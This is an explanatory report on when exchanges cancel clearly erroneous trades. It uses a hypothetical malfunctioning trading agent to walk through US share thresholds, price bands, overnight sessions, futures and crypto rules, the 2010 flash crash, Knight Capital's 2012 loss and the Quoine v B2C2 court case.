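If a stock last sold at $40 before the market opened, the threshold is 10%, or $4, so a purchase at $44 or more qualifies. The agent's purchase at $45 qualifies because it was 12.5% above the last sale. A purchase at $43.50 would have been only 8.75% above it, and the owner would have overpaid by $35,000 on 10,000 shares with no claim to cancellation.

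Because the threshold changes between price ranges, a one-cent difference in the last sale price can matter a great deal. If the last sale was at $25.00, a purchase outside normal hours has to reach $30 to qualify, but if the last sale was at $25.01, any price above about $27.51 is enough.

Passing the threshold does not guarantee a cancellation. Outside normal hours, the official can also consider system malfunctions, news about the company, recent trading halts, the stock's volume and volatility, and other circumstances. An agent's malfunction might support the owner's request to cancel, but a takeover announcement ten minutes before the trade would weigh against it.

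Nasdaq defines a clearly erroneous trade as one with an obvious error in any term, including the number of shares or the identity of the security, but its numerical test measures only how far the price is from the reference price. If an agent buys 10,000 shares instead of 100, or buys the wrong company's stock, and pays the market price, the trade stands. Agents that misread their instructions can easily make mistakes like these.

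Trades are also harder to cancel when an agent goes wrong in many stocks at once, as Knight Capital's trading program did in 2012. When 20 or more securities are involved, the exchanges agree on a common period and a common moment for setting reference prices, and cancel every trade in that period that was at least 30% away from its reference price. If the agent had bought 20 stocks within five minutes, each at 12.5% above its last sale, none of the purchases would have qualified for cancellation. The $40 stock would have had to trade at $52 or more. Once five or more securities are involved, the official also cannot consider the additional circumstances.

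### Choosing the reference price

The reference price is normally the last sale reported by any US market just before the trades under review. For trades outside normal hours, an official can choose another price if the last sale is a poor guide, for example after important news, in extreme volatility or when a stock has barely traded for some time. Suppose the company in item (a) had announced good news at 9:05 and the official decided that $44 was a fairer reference price. The agent's price of $45 would then be only 2.3% above it, and the trade would stand.

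A program can also distort the reference price with its own orders. If an agent pushes a stock from $40 to $45 in a series of small purchases, each one may be only a few cents above the last. Under the rules, the reference price is the last sale before the "execution(s) under review", which seems to allow an official to measure the whole series from $40. A broker asking to cancel the trades should list all the purchases together and explain that one faulty program made them.

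FINRA's rule also covers mistakes that last for days. If investors have traded a stock based on the same fundamentally wrong information about its issuance, an officer can void all the trades that have not reached their settlement date, regardless of the thresholds.

### Why most daytime trades cannot be reviewed

During normal hours, the Limit Up-Limit Down plan sets the price bands at a fixed percentage above and below a stock's average price over the previous five minutes. For stocks above $3, the percentage is generally 5% for large companies and 10% for most others. Exchanges must prevent trades outside the bands, and if a stock stays at a limit for 15 seconds, its main exchange pauses trading.

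Until 2022 the bands and the cancellation rules overlapped, so an exchange could cancel a trade that the bands had permitted. The 2020 text of FINRA's rule applied the 10%, 5% and 3% thresholds to ordinary trades in normal hours. If an investor bought a $100 share at $104, for example, the purchase was inside a 5% band but beyond the 3% threshold.

The exchanges had adopted fixed thresholds in September 2010 to limit their own discretion. For the "flash crash" of 6 May that year, they had chosen a cut-off of 60% only after the event. The price bands followed in 2013. Nasdaq BX, a smaller exchange in the Nasdaq group, explained the later change in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Nasdaq BX, Inc.; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness* (2022), a notice published by the US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It said that traders had long wanted certainty that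 trades inside the bands would stand, that the exchanges had narrowed the bands around the market's open in 2019, and that they considered it better to prevent a bad trade than to cancel it afterwards. The SEC approved the new rule for one Cboe exchange on 1 September 2022, and the other exchanges copied it.

The change helps anyone whose counterparty is a malfunctioning program and who hedges or resells straight away. But the program's owner can still lose a lot of money, because the bands limit the price of each trade, not the size of the order. A program that buys a million shares at 2% above a $20 price overpays by $400,000, and every trade can be inside the bands.

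Review remains possible during normal hours in a few situations:

- The security has no price bands. This includes rights and warrants, and it can include trades in a stock's opening auction.
- The bands were unavailable, a fault at the exchange let a trade through outside them, or the trade took place after the stock's main exchange had halted trading.
- The reference price was itself wrong, because of a corporate action, a new listing or a reopening without an auction after a pause.

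A fault in a customer's own program is not on the list.

Nasdaq BX's notice gives an example of a wrong reference price. A company combines every ten of its shares into one, so a stock that closed at $5 should open at about $50. It opens at $5 instead, and the price bands are set at $4.50 and $5.50. The bands are calculated correctly but from the wrong price, and anyone who sells receives about a tenth of what the shares are worth. The exchange can then use $50 as the reference price and cancel the trades. In another example, a stock worth $20 moves to an exchange from the over-the-counter market and opens at 20 cents because someone entered an order incorrectly.

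### Overnight trading

In December 2026 five US exchange groups opened overnight sessions. The exchanges now run from 9 p.m. on Sunday to 8 p.m. on Friday, New York time, with an hour's break each evening (Randall, 2026, *US exchanges launch 23/5 trading in significant shift for markets*). This gives a program that trades while its owner is asleep more opportunities to make expensive mistakes.

The cancellation rules apply at night with little change. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; NYSE Arca, Inc.; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness* (2026) records that NYSE Arca amended its rule in May so that overnight trades can be reviewed on the same basis as trades in its early and late sessions. Nasdaq decided to rely on its existing rule, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing* (2026). FINRA's rule already covered all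 trades outside normal hours and, as of July 2026, had last been amended in October 2022.

Overnight trading also has its own price bands, which the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) introduced for the hours from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. The bands stay fixed all night. They are based on two prices, the stock's official close and its last sale as of 7:45 p.m. The upper band is 20% above the higher price, and the lower band is 20% below the lower one. For stocks that closed at $1 or more, each band must be at least $3 away from the price it is based on.

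These bands are much wider than most of the cancellation thresholds, so an overnight trade can be inside the bands and still be clearly erroneous. The table shows the range for purchases, assuming the close, the 7:45 p.m. price and the last sale before the trade are equal.

| Last price | Lowest purchase price that qualifies for cancellation | Upper overnight band |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $12 | $13 |
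| $20 | $24 | $24 |
| $40 | $44 | $48 |
| $100 | $106 | $120 |

A buyer who overpays by 6% to 20% for the $100 stock has grounds for cancellation. For the $20 stock, the band and the threshold are the same, so review adds almost nothing unless the price has moved overnight.

The bands will rarely block a trade. In LULD Plan's *Twenty-Seventh Amendment of the Plan to Address Extraordinary Market Volatility* (2026), the exchanges used trading on Blue Ocean, the private venue that has handled most overnight volume, to estimate that the bands would affect about one security a night on average. Blue Ocean already rejected orders 20% away from its own reference price, so the exchanges had to count trades near an 18% limit instead. Cancellation is therefore the more important protection at night for most stocks above $25.

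The outcome of a cancellation request is also less predictable overnight than in the morning. Randall cites figures showing that overnight trading made up about 0.8% of the value of US share trading in the second quarter of 2026, and that the gap between buying and selling prices was about three times wider than usual for S&P 500 companies. The last sale of a rarely traded stock could be hours old, which gives an official more reason to choose a different reference price. Clancy (2026), in *Limit band risks stale prices in 24/7 markets, SEC warned*, reported concerns at a roundtable that the limit bands themselves could leave stocks trading at unrealistic values.

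The 30-minute deadline also applies overnight. If an agent overpays at 2:00 a.m., its owner has until 2:30 to notice the trade and reach someone at the broker who can file a request.

The exchanges plan to replace the overnight bands in 2027 with ones that move with the market and may be narrower. If they do, they could use the arguments from 2022 to end most overnight reviews as well, but they have not proposed this.

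### Items (a) and (b)

The agent made purchase (a) at 9:10 a.m., when no price bands were in force. The overnight bands had ended at 4:00 and the daytime ones had not begun. The price was 12.5% above the last sale, exceeding the 10% threshold. If the trade executed on an exchange and the broker files by 9:40, the owner has a strong case. If the exchange cancels the trade, the owner gives up the shares, does not pay the $450,000 and avoids the $50,000 loss.

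If the broker misses the deadline, the exchange could accept a late request until 10:10, but only for an extreme trade, meaning one where the agent paid more than $52 or more than the stock's highest price of the past year. A $45 trade would qualify only if it set a new 52-week high. If a dealer filled the order off-exchange, the owner has no right to a review, and no deadline applies.

While a request is pending, the owner should not sell the shares, because a cancellation would then leave them 10,000 short.

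The purchase in item (b) stands because it was made inside the bands during normal hours, at 2% above the last price, and none of the exceptions applies. The older rules would not have allowed a cancellation either, because they required a price of at least $22. The owner has to bear the loss but can sell the shares immediately, since there is no cancellation request for the sale to interfere with.

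### Futures, options and the Tokyo rule

A US futures exchange will often correct the price of a mistaken trade instead of cancelling it. Under Rule 588 of CME Group, the largest US futures exchange operator, trades ordinarily stand if their price is within a set range around the contract's fair value. If a trade is outside the range, CME's staff can move its price to the edge of the range. Users have eight minutes to request a review.

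Suppose an index future has a fair value of 5,000 points, the range is 10 points either way, and each point is worth $50. An agent buys one contract at 5,050. CME changes the price to 5,010, which cuts the agent's loss from $2,500 to $500. The seller has still sold at slightly more than fair value. If the seller has already hedged by buying at 5,005, the hedge still offsets the sale, whereas a cancellation would have left the seller with an unwanted contract.

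CME's staff can also cancel trades, including when a fault in the trading system has disrupted the market. They have broad discretion to cancel a trade if letting it stand could damage the market's integrity. The London Metal Exchange relied on similarly broad powers when it cancelled several hours of nickel trades in March 2022. At CME, a party whose mistaken order leads to an adjustment or cancellation may have to compensate others for losses they can prove, but the US rules for shares have no such provision.

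US options exchanges have shared a common rule on obvious errors since 2015. They compare the trade price with a theoretical price, usually taken from the best quotation just before the trade, and measure the difference in dollars. For an option worth $4, a difference of 40 cents counts as an obvious error. If a customer's agent pays $4.60, the exchange would normally reduce the price to $4.30, but it cancels the trade if the adjusted price would be worse than the customer's limit. Customers have 30 minutes to file and professional traders have 15. For the largest errors, $1 or more on this option, both have until the next morning.

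Tokyo's approach to shares is very different. In December 2005 a broker, Mizuho Securities, meant to sell one share of a newly listed company, J-Com, for ¥610,000 and instead offered 610,000 shares, about 40 times the number in existence, at ¥1 each. The Tokyo Stock Exchange later gave itself the power to cancel trades resulting from a mistaken order, but only where settlement would be extremely difficult and the market could fall into disorder. A purchase like item (a) would fall well short of that standard, because the buyer can pay, the seller can deliver, and the only problem is a bad price.

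### Crypto exchanges

Crypto exchanges write their own terms on mistaken trades, which may not include thresholds like those for US shares. On 21 November 2026, the price of bitcoin on Kraken's Canadian-dollar market fell to about 71% below its US-dollar price. Kraken let the trades stand, so anyone who sold $10,000 worth of bitcoin at the lowest price received about $2,900.

For a US-listed share, price bands would have blocked such a trade during the day. Outside normal hours, a price 6% too low would have been enough to request cancellation. An agent that sold on Kraken during the price fall may have done nothing unusual, because a standing instruction to limit losses by selling if the price drops to a certain level would have triggered a sale.

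An exchange can also let the trades stand and compensate customers for their losses. In June 2017 a large sell order on GDAX, a trading platform owned by Coinbase, briefly drove the price of ether from more than $300 to 10 cents. Coinbase honoured the trades, so buyers kept their ether, but it voluntarily used company money to reimburse customers whose holdings had been sold automatically as the price fell. Unless the exchange has promised reimbursement in its terms, an owner whose agent sells into such a crash has to ask it to pay voluntarily or go to court.

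## What was cancelled and what stood in 2010 and 2012

US exchanges adopted their thresholds for cancelling mistaken share trades because of the events of 6 May 2010, when they had to pick a cut-off after the trades had already happened. Cancellations then rescued thousands of sellers. On 1 August 2012, a software fault at the broker Knight Capital severely tested the new rules. Cancellation did almost nothing for Knight, which lost more than $460 million.

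### The flash crash and stub quotes

Share prices were already falling on 6 May 2010 because investors were worried about European government debt. Soon after 2:30 p.m., the main indexes fell more than another 5% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. Staff of the SEC and of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, examined the trading records and published their first report, *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), on 18 May.

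Most shares followed the market. For about 86% of securities, the day's lowest price was less than 10% below the price at 2:40 p.m. The others fell further, and some traded at one cent. The best bid for Accenture, a consulting company, dropped from about $30 to one cent in seven seconds, and the share price recovered seconds later.

Accenture's one-cent price came from a *stub quote*, a placeholder that a market maker posts without intending to trade at it. A market maker is a dealer that offers both to buy and to sell a share, usually in return for lower fees or other privileges. Exchanges required market makers to quote a price on each side, but some no longer required those prices to be near the market price. On those exchanges, a dealer that did not want to trade could comply by bidding one cent and asking $100,000.

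Stub quotes normally do no harm because orders are filled at better prices first. On 6 May the better bids ran out. Many sellers had used market orders, which execute at the best available price, and that price was now the stub. The same thing happened to buyers when the better offers ran out. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, told a Senate Banking Committee hearing two weeks after the crash that five stocks, including Apple, had traded at $100,000 (*Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge*, hearing transcript, 2010).

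Some of the sellers were probably investors with stop-loss orders, which turn into market orders to sell when the price falls to a set level. Many others were short sellers, who sell shares they do not own and have to buy them later. According to the CFTC and SEC staff, short sales made up about 70% of the trades against stub quotes between 2:45 and 2:50, and about 90% in the next five minutes. Someone who sold Accenture short at a cent and bought it back at $40 would have lost $39.99 per share. A person seems unlikely to have chosen that trade, so most of these short sales presumably came from automated orders.

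### The 60% line

That evening the exchanges and FINRA agreed to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices 60% or more away from the last price at or before 2:40. The table gives the staff's count of the cancelled trades. An exchange-traded fund (ETF) is a fund whose shares trade on an exchange, and most track an index.

| Cancelled on 6 May 2010 | Number |
|---|---|
| Trades | 20,761 |
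| Securities affected, out of 7,878 traded | 326 |
| ETFs among those securities | 227 |
| Shares | 5.6 million |
| Value of those shares at 2:40 prices | $212.4 million |
| Trades at five cents or less | 7,416 |
| Trades above the 2:40 price | 3,560 |

The market handled about 7.3 million trades in those twenty minutes, so the exchanges cancelled roughly three in every thousand. None of the cancelled trades were in the 30 companies of the Dow Jones index, and only 12 S&P 500 companies had any. Nasdaq accounted for 59% of the cancellations. The New York Stock Exchange had none, probably because its system slows trading in a share whose price moves sharply.

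The staff's figures do not fully match the announced rule. About 2,500 of the cancelled trades took place outside the twenty minutes, and about 1,160 were less than 60% away from the 2:40 price, nearly all of them after 3 p.m. The exchanges may have cancelled these in ordinary reviews of individual errors.

In ordinary reviews at that time, the exchanges typically used a threshold of 10% to 20%. The CFTC and SEC staff linked the much higher 60% threshold to the scale of the disruption, but did not explain why the exchanges chose it over, say, 40%. Schapiro told the Senate Banking Committee that "it feels quite arbitrary" and left it to the exchanges to defend their choice.

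A likely reason is that a lower threshold would have included far more trades, many of which reflected a real fall in the market. The staff's breakdown of ETF trades below the 2:40 price shows roughly how many.

| Price compared with 2:40 | ETF trades | Result under the 60% rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 20% lower | 13,607 | Stood |
| 20% to 60% lower | 8,054 | Stood |
| 60% to 100% lower | 11,080 | Cancelled |

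If the cancellation threshold had been 20%, the exchanges would have cancelled another 8,054 ETF trades. At 10%, they would have cancelled another 21,661, more than they actually cancelled that day across all securities.

The 60% cutoff left many people with bad trades. The sellers in the middle row of the table sold about 2.6 million ETF shares. The dollar totals in the staff report imply that they received between $30 million and $48 million less than those shares had been worth at 2:40, and the general fall in the market explains only a small part of the gap. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* noted that the exchanges had let many more trades stand at badly depressed prices than they had cancelled.

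A cut-off also treats nearly identical trades very differently. If a fund was trading at $50 at 2:40, the cut-off was $20. An investor who sold 1,000 shares at $20.00 got them back and lost nothing, while one who sold 1,000 shares at $20.01 lost about $30,000.

Themis Trading, a US brokerage, criticised the 60% figure on its blog the next day. It gave the example of an investor who had bought a share at $21 and placed a stop-loss order at $20 to limit the loss to about a dollar. If the order executed at $9, which is 55% below $20, the sale would stand and the investor would lose $12 a share. The investor would lose nothing on an execution at $7, because the exchanges would cancel it.

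Buyers had the opposite complaint. A buyer at 59% below the 2:40 price kept a large profit, while a buyer at 61% below lost it. Buyers who had already resold the shares could also be left owing shares they no longer had, if their purchase was cancelled and their sale stood.

### When an exchange cancels only the purchase

For example, a share priced at $40 at 2:40 has a cancellation line of $16. At 2:47 a trader thinks its price of $15 is absurdly low and buys 1,000 shares. Two minutes later the trader sells them for $30 each and appears to have made $15,000. That evening the exchange cancels the purchase because $15 is below the line. The sale stands because $30 is 25% away from the 2:40 price.

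The trader has sold 1,000 shares without having bought any. The market is closed, and the share opens at $39 the next morning. The trader pays $39,000 for the shares needed to deliver what they sold for $30,000, and loses $9,000. The table shows each party's gain or loss, valuing the shares at $39.

| Outcome | Original seller | Trader | Final buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both trades stand | −$24,000 | +$15,000 | +$9,000 |
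| Only the purchase is void | 0 | −$9,000 | +$9,000 |
| Both trades are void | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cancellation moves $24,000 from the trader to the original seller. The trader made no error and, by buying when few others would, helped to stop the price from falling further. The final buyer also paid well below the normal price, but keeps the gain because $30 is not far enough below it for the trade to be cancelled.

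Under the usual 20% threshold, the cut-off would have been $32. The exchange would then have cancelled both trades, leaving the trader with no gain or loss. The unusually lenient cut-off causes the harm in this example, but any cut-off will cancel some purchases and let the sales that followed them stand. In a fast recovery, many traders will have bought below the cut-off and sold above it.

Traders who hedged in another market had the same problem. Someone who bought a cheap index ETF might have sold stock index futures at the same time to protect against a further fall. CME Group reports that nobody cancelled or disputed a trade in its stock index futures that afternoon, so if the stock exchange cancelled the ETF purchase, the trader was left with only the futures sale in a rising market.

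CME Group also contrasts its own settled trades with share trades, many of which were still unsettled on 10 May. The comparison is a little unfair, because US share trades took three business days to settle in 2010. A trade made on Thursday 6 May was not due to settle until Tuesday 11 May, even if nobody had questioned it.

### How Knight Capital turned 212 orders into four million trades

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, a router called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges and other venues. The SEC's order closing its case against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes how the router failed.

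In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched that function on. In 2005 Knight had moved the part of the program that counted the shares traded for each order, and had never retested the old function. Without the count, the function could not detect when an order was complete.

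When the market opened on 1 August, customers' orders carrying the reused setting reached the eighth server. The server sent small orders for each one and kept sending them after the customer's order had been filled. The extra trades were for Knight's own account.

Knight's staff could see a huge position building up but could not tell where it came from, because the account holding it collected unmatched trades from several sources. They then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which activated the old function on those servers too and increased the number of orders. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent 97 emails about the fault to a group of employees. Nobody acted on them, since Knight had not designed the messages as alerts.

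Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the router. By then 212 customer orders had produced more than 4 million executions in 154 stocks, totaling 397 million shares. Knight owned about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of the stocks (a *long* position) and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in the other 74 (a *short* position).

### Six stocks out of 154

The 30% threshold for errors involving 20 or more securities was already in force, and only six securities had trades far enough from their reference prices to be cancelled. Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital trading malfunction spooks trading on New York Stock Exchange* lists the six securities with the exchange's price limits. The exchange cancelled Wizzard Software trades at $4.68 or more, which is exactly 30% above $3.60.

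Wizzard was an extreme case. It had closed at $3.50 the night before and went above $14, according to Wagner's October 2012 article, *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*, yet a purchase at $4.60 stood. Molycorp, a mining company, was more typical of the shares that moved a lot. The Daily Maverick reported that it swung between $14.35 and $17.50 in the first 45 minutes. The higher price is 22% above the lower one, so no two trades in that range could have been 30% apart.

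The SEC found that in 75 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than a fifth of the trading volume and contributed to price moves of more than 5%. In 37 of those, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for over half the volume. Knight had caused these serious distortions by mistake, but nearly all of the trades were well inside the 30% limit.

A more generous threshold would have raised a practical problem, because Knight needed 45 minutes to stop the router. Under a 30-minute filing deadline, like the one US exchanges use today, the deadline for the earliest trades would have passed before Knight made the last ones.

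### How the loss passed $460 million

Knight had to close everything else with offsetting trades, selling the shares it had bought and buying back those it had sold. On 2 August Knight Capital Group (2012) announced that it had traded out of the whole position at a pre-tax loss of about $440 million. Popper (2012) calculated in the *New York Times* that this was about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted. By October the total loss was $461.1 million, according to Wagner.

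Overall market movement explains little of this loss. Knight's long position exceeded its short position by only about $350 million, so a 1% fall in all share prices would have cost it about $3.5 million. It lost the money on individual stocks because its own orders moved their prices.

Suppose a faulty program keeps buying a $10 stock until the price reaches $11, paying $10.50 a share on average. When the program stops, the extra demand disappears and the price returns to $10. The firm then sells its shares quickly, which pushes the price down, and gets $9.80 on average. It loses 70 cents a share, 50 cents from overpaying while the program ran and 20 cents from selling quickly. This is 6.7% of what it paid, compared with Knight's loss of about 6.9% of the combined value of its long and short positions.

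The first part of such a loss exists as soon as the program stops, although the firm may not know its size yet. The second part depends on how fast the firm has to trade. Selling over several weeks would have disturbed prices less, but Knight could not wait. Brokers must hold a minimum amount of capital against their positions, and the SEC recorded that the episode left Knight with significant problems meeting that requirement. Knight had also made many of its short sales without arranging to borrow the shares, which it still had to deliver.

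Knight reported a loss of $764.3 million for the quarter, including a $143 million charge for damage to its brand and competitive position. Within a year it had merged with another trading firm, Getco.

### Selling the shares in item (b)

The owner of the invented agent is in Knight's position on a smaller scale. In item (b), the agent bought 50,000 shares at $20.40 when the last price was $20, and no exchange will cancel the trade. To sell the shares, the owner has to accept the bids in the market. Suppose the bids are as follows.

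| Price bid | Shares wanted | Owner receives |
|---|---|---|
| $19.95 | 20,000 | $399,000 |
| $19.90 | 20,000 | $398,000 |
| $19.80 | 10,000 | $198,000 |
| Average: $19.90 | 50,000 | $995,000 |

The agent paid $1,020,000, so the owner loses $25,000 before fees. The agent overpaid by $20,000, and selling at once cost the other $5,000. The cost of selling grows faster than the position, because each further block of shares goes to a lower bidder. If the agent had bought 100,000 shares, the second 50,000 would have sold for less than $19.80 each.

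The owner could sell in small lots over the day and hope that new buyers turn up near $20. That would save at most $5,000 if the price stayed where it was. But each ten-cent price move changes the holding's value by $5,000, and a $20 share can easily move that much in a few minutes. An owner who has no reason to want the shares should normally sell them at once, and item (b) then closes with a loss of $25,000.

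### The case for cancelling trades

Cancellation keeps an obvious error from ruining someone. In the ETF data for 6 May 2010, 3.25 million shares sold for at least 90% less than they had been worth a few minutes earlier. The sellers received about $500,000 in total, or 15 cents a share. An investor whose savings were in one of those funds could have lost nearly everything through a single stop-loss order.

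The buyers at five cents or less were mostly market makers whose stub quotes had executed. They had not meant to buy anything, and most presumably had no plans that depended on the shares. Cancelling the trades deprived them of a windfall. The usual objection to cancellation, that a counterparty has relied on the trade, has little force in cases like these.

The objection gets stronger as the price gets closer to normal. Many who traded with Knight believed they were dealing at a market price, and some had probably resold or hedged within seconds. By cancelling all 4 million executions, the exchanges would have put a very large number of firms in the same position as the trader who bought at $15 and sold at $30.

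Yet letting trades stand can hurt parties who were not at fault. The SEC noted that Knight's orders led some other participants to trade at worse prices than they otherwise would have. An investor who bought one of the inflated stocks that morning overpaid because of Knight's software and had no more right to a cancellation than Knight did.

### The case against

Jim Bunning, a Republican senator who had spent 31 years in the securities business, called the 2010 cancellations unfair at the Senate Banking Committee hearing. He described them as a "bailout of sellers" who had chosen to use market orders. He argued that exchanges weaken market discipline when they rescue people from the results of careless orders.

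Bunning's view is that someone who places a market order agrees to sell at any price and so accepts the risk of a very low one, since they could have set a minimum price instead. The reply is that sellers reasonably expected "the best available price" to be one that another person was actually willing to pay, and most private investors had never heard of stub quotes. This reply works for a sale at one cent, but not for a sale at 61% below the 2:40 price to a buyer who had deliberately placed a bid there. The exchanges also cancelled sales of the second kind.

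There is little direct evidence that cancellation makes people careless. After the Knight episode, an unnamed executive told the Daily Maverick that firms would take more care if exchanges put them in a "penalty box" for such errors. But Knight's own history suggests that losses alone don't make a firm careful enough. The SEC found that in October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks kept using data from a weekend test after the market opened on Monday. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system but did not check whether its other systems could send mistaken orders, and ten months later one of them did.

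In November 2010 the SEC tried a more direct way of making brokers careful. It adopted a rule requiring brokers with access to an exchange to have controls against erroneous orders and orders that exceed preset limits. The rule was in force when Knight's router failed, and the SEC found that Knight had broken it. For example, Knight had a $2 million limit on the account in which the unwanted shares accumulated, but nothing stopped the router when the account exceeded it. A working limit would have saved Knight far more money than any plausible cancellation rule.

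The other main objection is that cancelling trades can reduce liquidity, the presence of people willing to buy when others want to sell. People who buy at low prices provide liquidity in a crash, but their trades are the ones an exchange is most likely to cancel. Schapiro herself asked the senators why anyone would buy at a very low price if the trade might not stand.

A little arithmetic shows how much the risk matters. Suppose a dealer buys a share at price *b* and resells it at price *s*, after which the share returns to its normal price *v*. If both trades stand, the dealer makes *s* − *b*. If the exchange cancels only the purchase, the dealer has to replace the share and loses *v* − *s*. Let *p* be the probability of that happening. The dealer's expected profit is

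(1 − *p*)(*s* − *b*) − *p*(*v* − *s*)

and it falls to zero when *p* = (*s* − *b*) / (*v* − *b*).

For the trader who bought at $15, sold at $30 and saw the share return to $39, the break-even probability of cancellation is 15/24, or 62.5%. Buying was a good bet if the chance of cancellation was below that. For a dealer who buys at $28 and sells at $30, the break-even probability is only 2/11, or 18%. Dealers who work with small margins therefore have the most reason to leave the market when they do not know the cancellation threshold. On 6 May 2010, usual practice pointed to a threshold 10% to 20% below the 2:40 price, but the actual threshold was 60% below. Anyone who bought a $40 share for between $16 and $36 had to guess whether the trade would stand.

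The evidence from that day is consistent with this, though not conclusive. Several firms' automated systems shut themselves off when prices moved too far, and people then had to decide whether to resume. According to FOW, which quotes the regulators' final report, firms said they had considered several concerns, including the chance that exchanges would cancel their trades, possible errors in the data and their own risk limits. The firms' accounts do not show how many would have stayed if they had known the rule in advance.

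For the preliminary report, CFTC and SEC staff examined the ten largest suppliers of liquidity on each exchange. As a group, these firms kept supplying more liquidity than they took, and supplied more as volume rose after 2:40. The staff cautioned that the totals could hide large differences between firms and did not account for the prices at which the firms were willing to trade. A dealer who lowers a bid from $38 to $20 is still supplying liquidity, but a seller who accepts the new bid receives much less.

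### What changed between the two days

Schapiro wanted cancellation rules that people could know in advance and fewer trades that needed cancelling, but she did not ask the exchanges to stop cancelling trades altogether. The fixed thresholds of September 2010 met the first aim. One-sided cancellation remained a problem, but a buyer who knows that the line for a large event is 30% can bid just above it and be confident that the trade will stand.

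For the second aim, the exchanges introduced pauses for individual stocks. If a share in the S&P 500 moved 10% or more within five minutes, trading in it stopped for five minutes so that buyers and sellers could return. The exchanges introduced the pauses as a trial and planned to extend them to other securities, including ETFs. The price bands that now limit daytime trading came later.

The futures market had already provided some evidence for pauses. At 2:45:28 p.m. on 6 May, CME Group's system halted trading in the main stock index future for five seconds because the next trade would have triggered a chain of stop-loss orders. The price began to recover after the pause. One episode can't prove that the pause caused the recovery, but no futures trades were cancelled that day, which is consistent with the pause having helped.

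The exchanges also banned stub quotes before the end of 2010 and required market makers to keep their quotes within a set distance of the market price. In February 2010, before the crash, the SEC had adopted a rule that restricts short sales once a share has fallen 10% from the previous day's close, but brokers did not have to comply until the end of February 2011. The rule would have applied to the many short sales made at a few cents during the crash.

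After Knight's failure, Schapiro said that these measures had worked. *SEC* (2012), a note by the law firm CMS, quotes her as saying that pauses had halted trading in some of the stocks and that clear cancellation rules had given the market certainty. Her claim about certainty is well supported. The New York Stock Exchange named the six stocks and published their price limits on the same day, and a trader who had sold to Knight at 20% above the normal price could tell from the rules that the sale would stand.

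It is much harder to say whether that certainty kept dealers in the market, because the disruption on 1 August 2012 was far milder and gave them less reason to leave. Prices of most of the 154 stocks moved by a few percent, and the wider market did not fall with them.

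## Challenging a cancellation, or a refusal to cancel, in court

The side that loses an exchange's ruling on a mistaken trade can sometimes go to court to overturn a cancellation or to recover a loss that the exchange could have prevented. Judges decide whether the exchange had the power to act as it did, whether the buyer and seller had a valid contract, and who has to pay. They do not repeat the exchange's review of the price. Courts in Singapore, London and Tokyo have each ruled on a large case of this kind, with very different results.

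### A crypto trade at 250 times the market price

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and was also its main market maker. Its quoting program copied prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program. The program lost its price data and stopped placing orders to trade ether for bitcoin. The Singapore Court of Appeal's judgment in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) describes what followed.

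Over the next six days, other traders used up most of the remaining orders. On 19 April Quoine's system calculated, from a nearly empty order book, that two customers could no longer cover the ether they had borrowed. It automatically bought ether for them at the best available price. That price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose program normally worked out its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. When there were too few orders, the program used a price that its designer, Maxime Boonen, had set in advance. This price was 10 bitcoin for one ether, when the market rate was about 0.04.

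The two programs made 13 trades. B2C2 gave up about 309 ether, worth roughly 12 bitcoin at the market rate, and received about 3,093 bitcoin. One of the two customers owned only 13.5 bitcoin, but Quoine's system had sold some 3,000 for that customer. Quoine reversed all 13 trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Under Quoine's contract with its users, a filled order was "irreversible". Quoine relied instead on a risk statement on its website, which warned that the exchange might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value". The judges held that this warning was not part of the contract, because Quoine had posted it without telling users that it changed their terms. An owner who expects a crypto exchange to cancel a mistaken trade should therefore check that the contract itself gives the exchange that power.

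### Unilateral mistake and the programmer's knowledge

Quoine's main defence was *unilateral mistake*, a doctrine that can release a party from a contract because of its own error. Singapore law recognises two forms. At common law, the contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term, such as the price, and the other actually knew. In equity, a more flexible body of law, a court can set the contract aside if the other party acted unconscionably and ought to have known of the mistake.

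At common law, the mistake must be about a term of the contract. In *Smith v Hughes*, an English case of 1871, a racehorse trainer bought new oats from a farmer, thinking they were old. The sale was binding if the farmer merely knew that the trainer thought the oats were old, but not if he knew that the trainer thought the farmer was promising to supply old oats. A seller who types a share price of $4 instead of $40 is mistaken about a term, but a buyer who pays $40 after misreading the company's accounts is not.

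Four of the five judges held that Quoine's customers had not been mistaken about a term of the contract. The customers had wrongly assumed that the platform would keep working, or that safeguards would stop trading if it failed. Their orders were to buy at the best available price, and the system had done that.

The majority also considered what B2C2 would have known if there had been a relevant mistake. The trades happened around midnight, and nobody at B2C2 knew about them. Its program was *deterministic*, meaning it always produced the same output from the same input. Because the program could do only what Boonen had written it to do, the majority examined his state of mind, asking whether he had known, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he had set it to take advantage of that.

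Boonen's knowledge mattered from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. Otherwise a programmer could discover an error, leave the program running to profit from it and still claim to have been innocent when writing the code.

The evidence supported Boonen. He had lowered the fallback price to 50 bitcoin and then to 10, and the trial judge accepted that the main purpose of the fallback price was to keep the program running and protect B2C2 in an empty market. The morning after the trades, he sent Quoine an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown", but the majority said this showed only what he thought after the trades.

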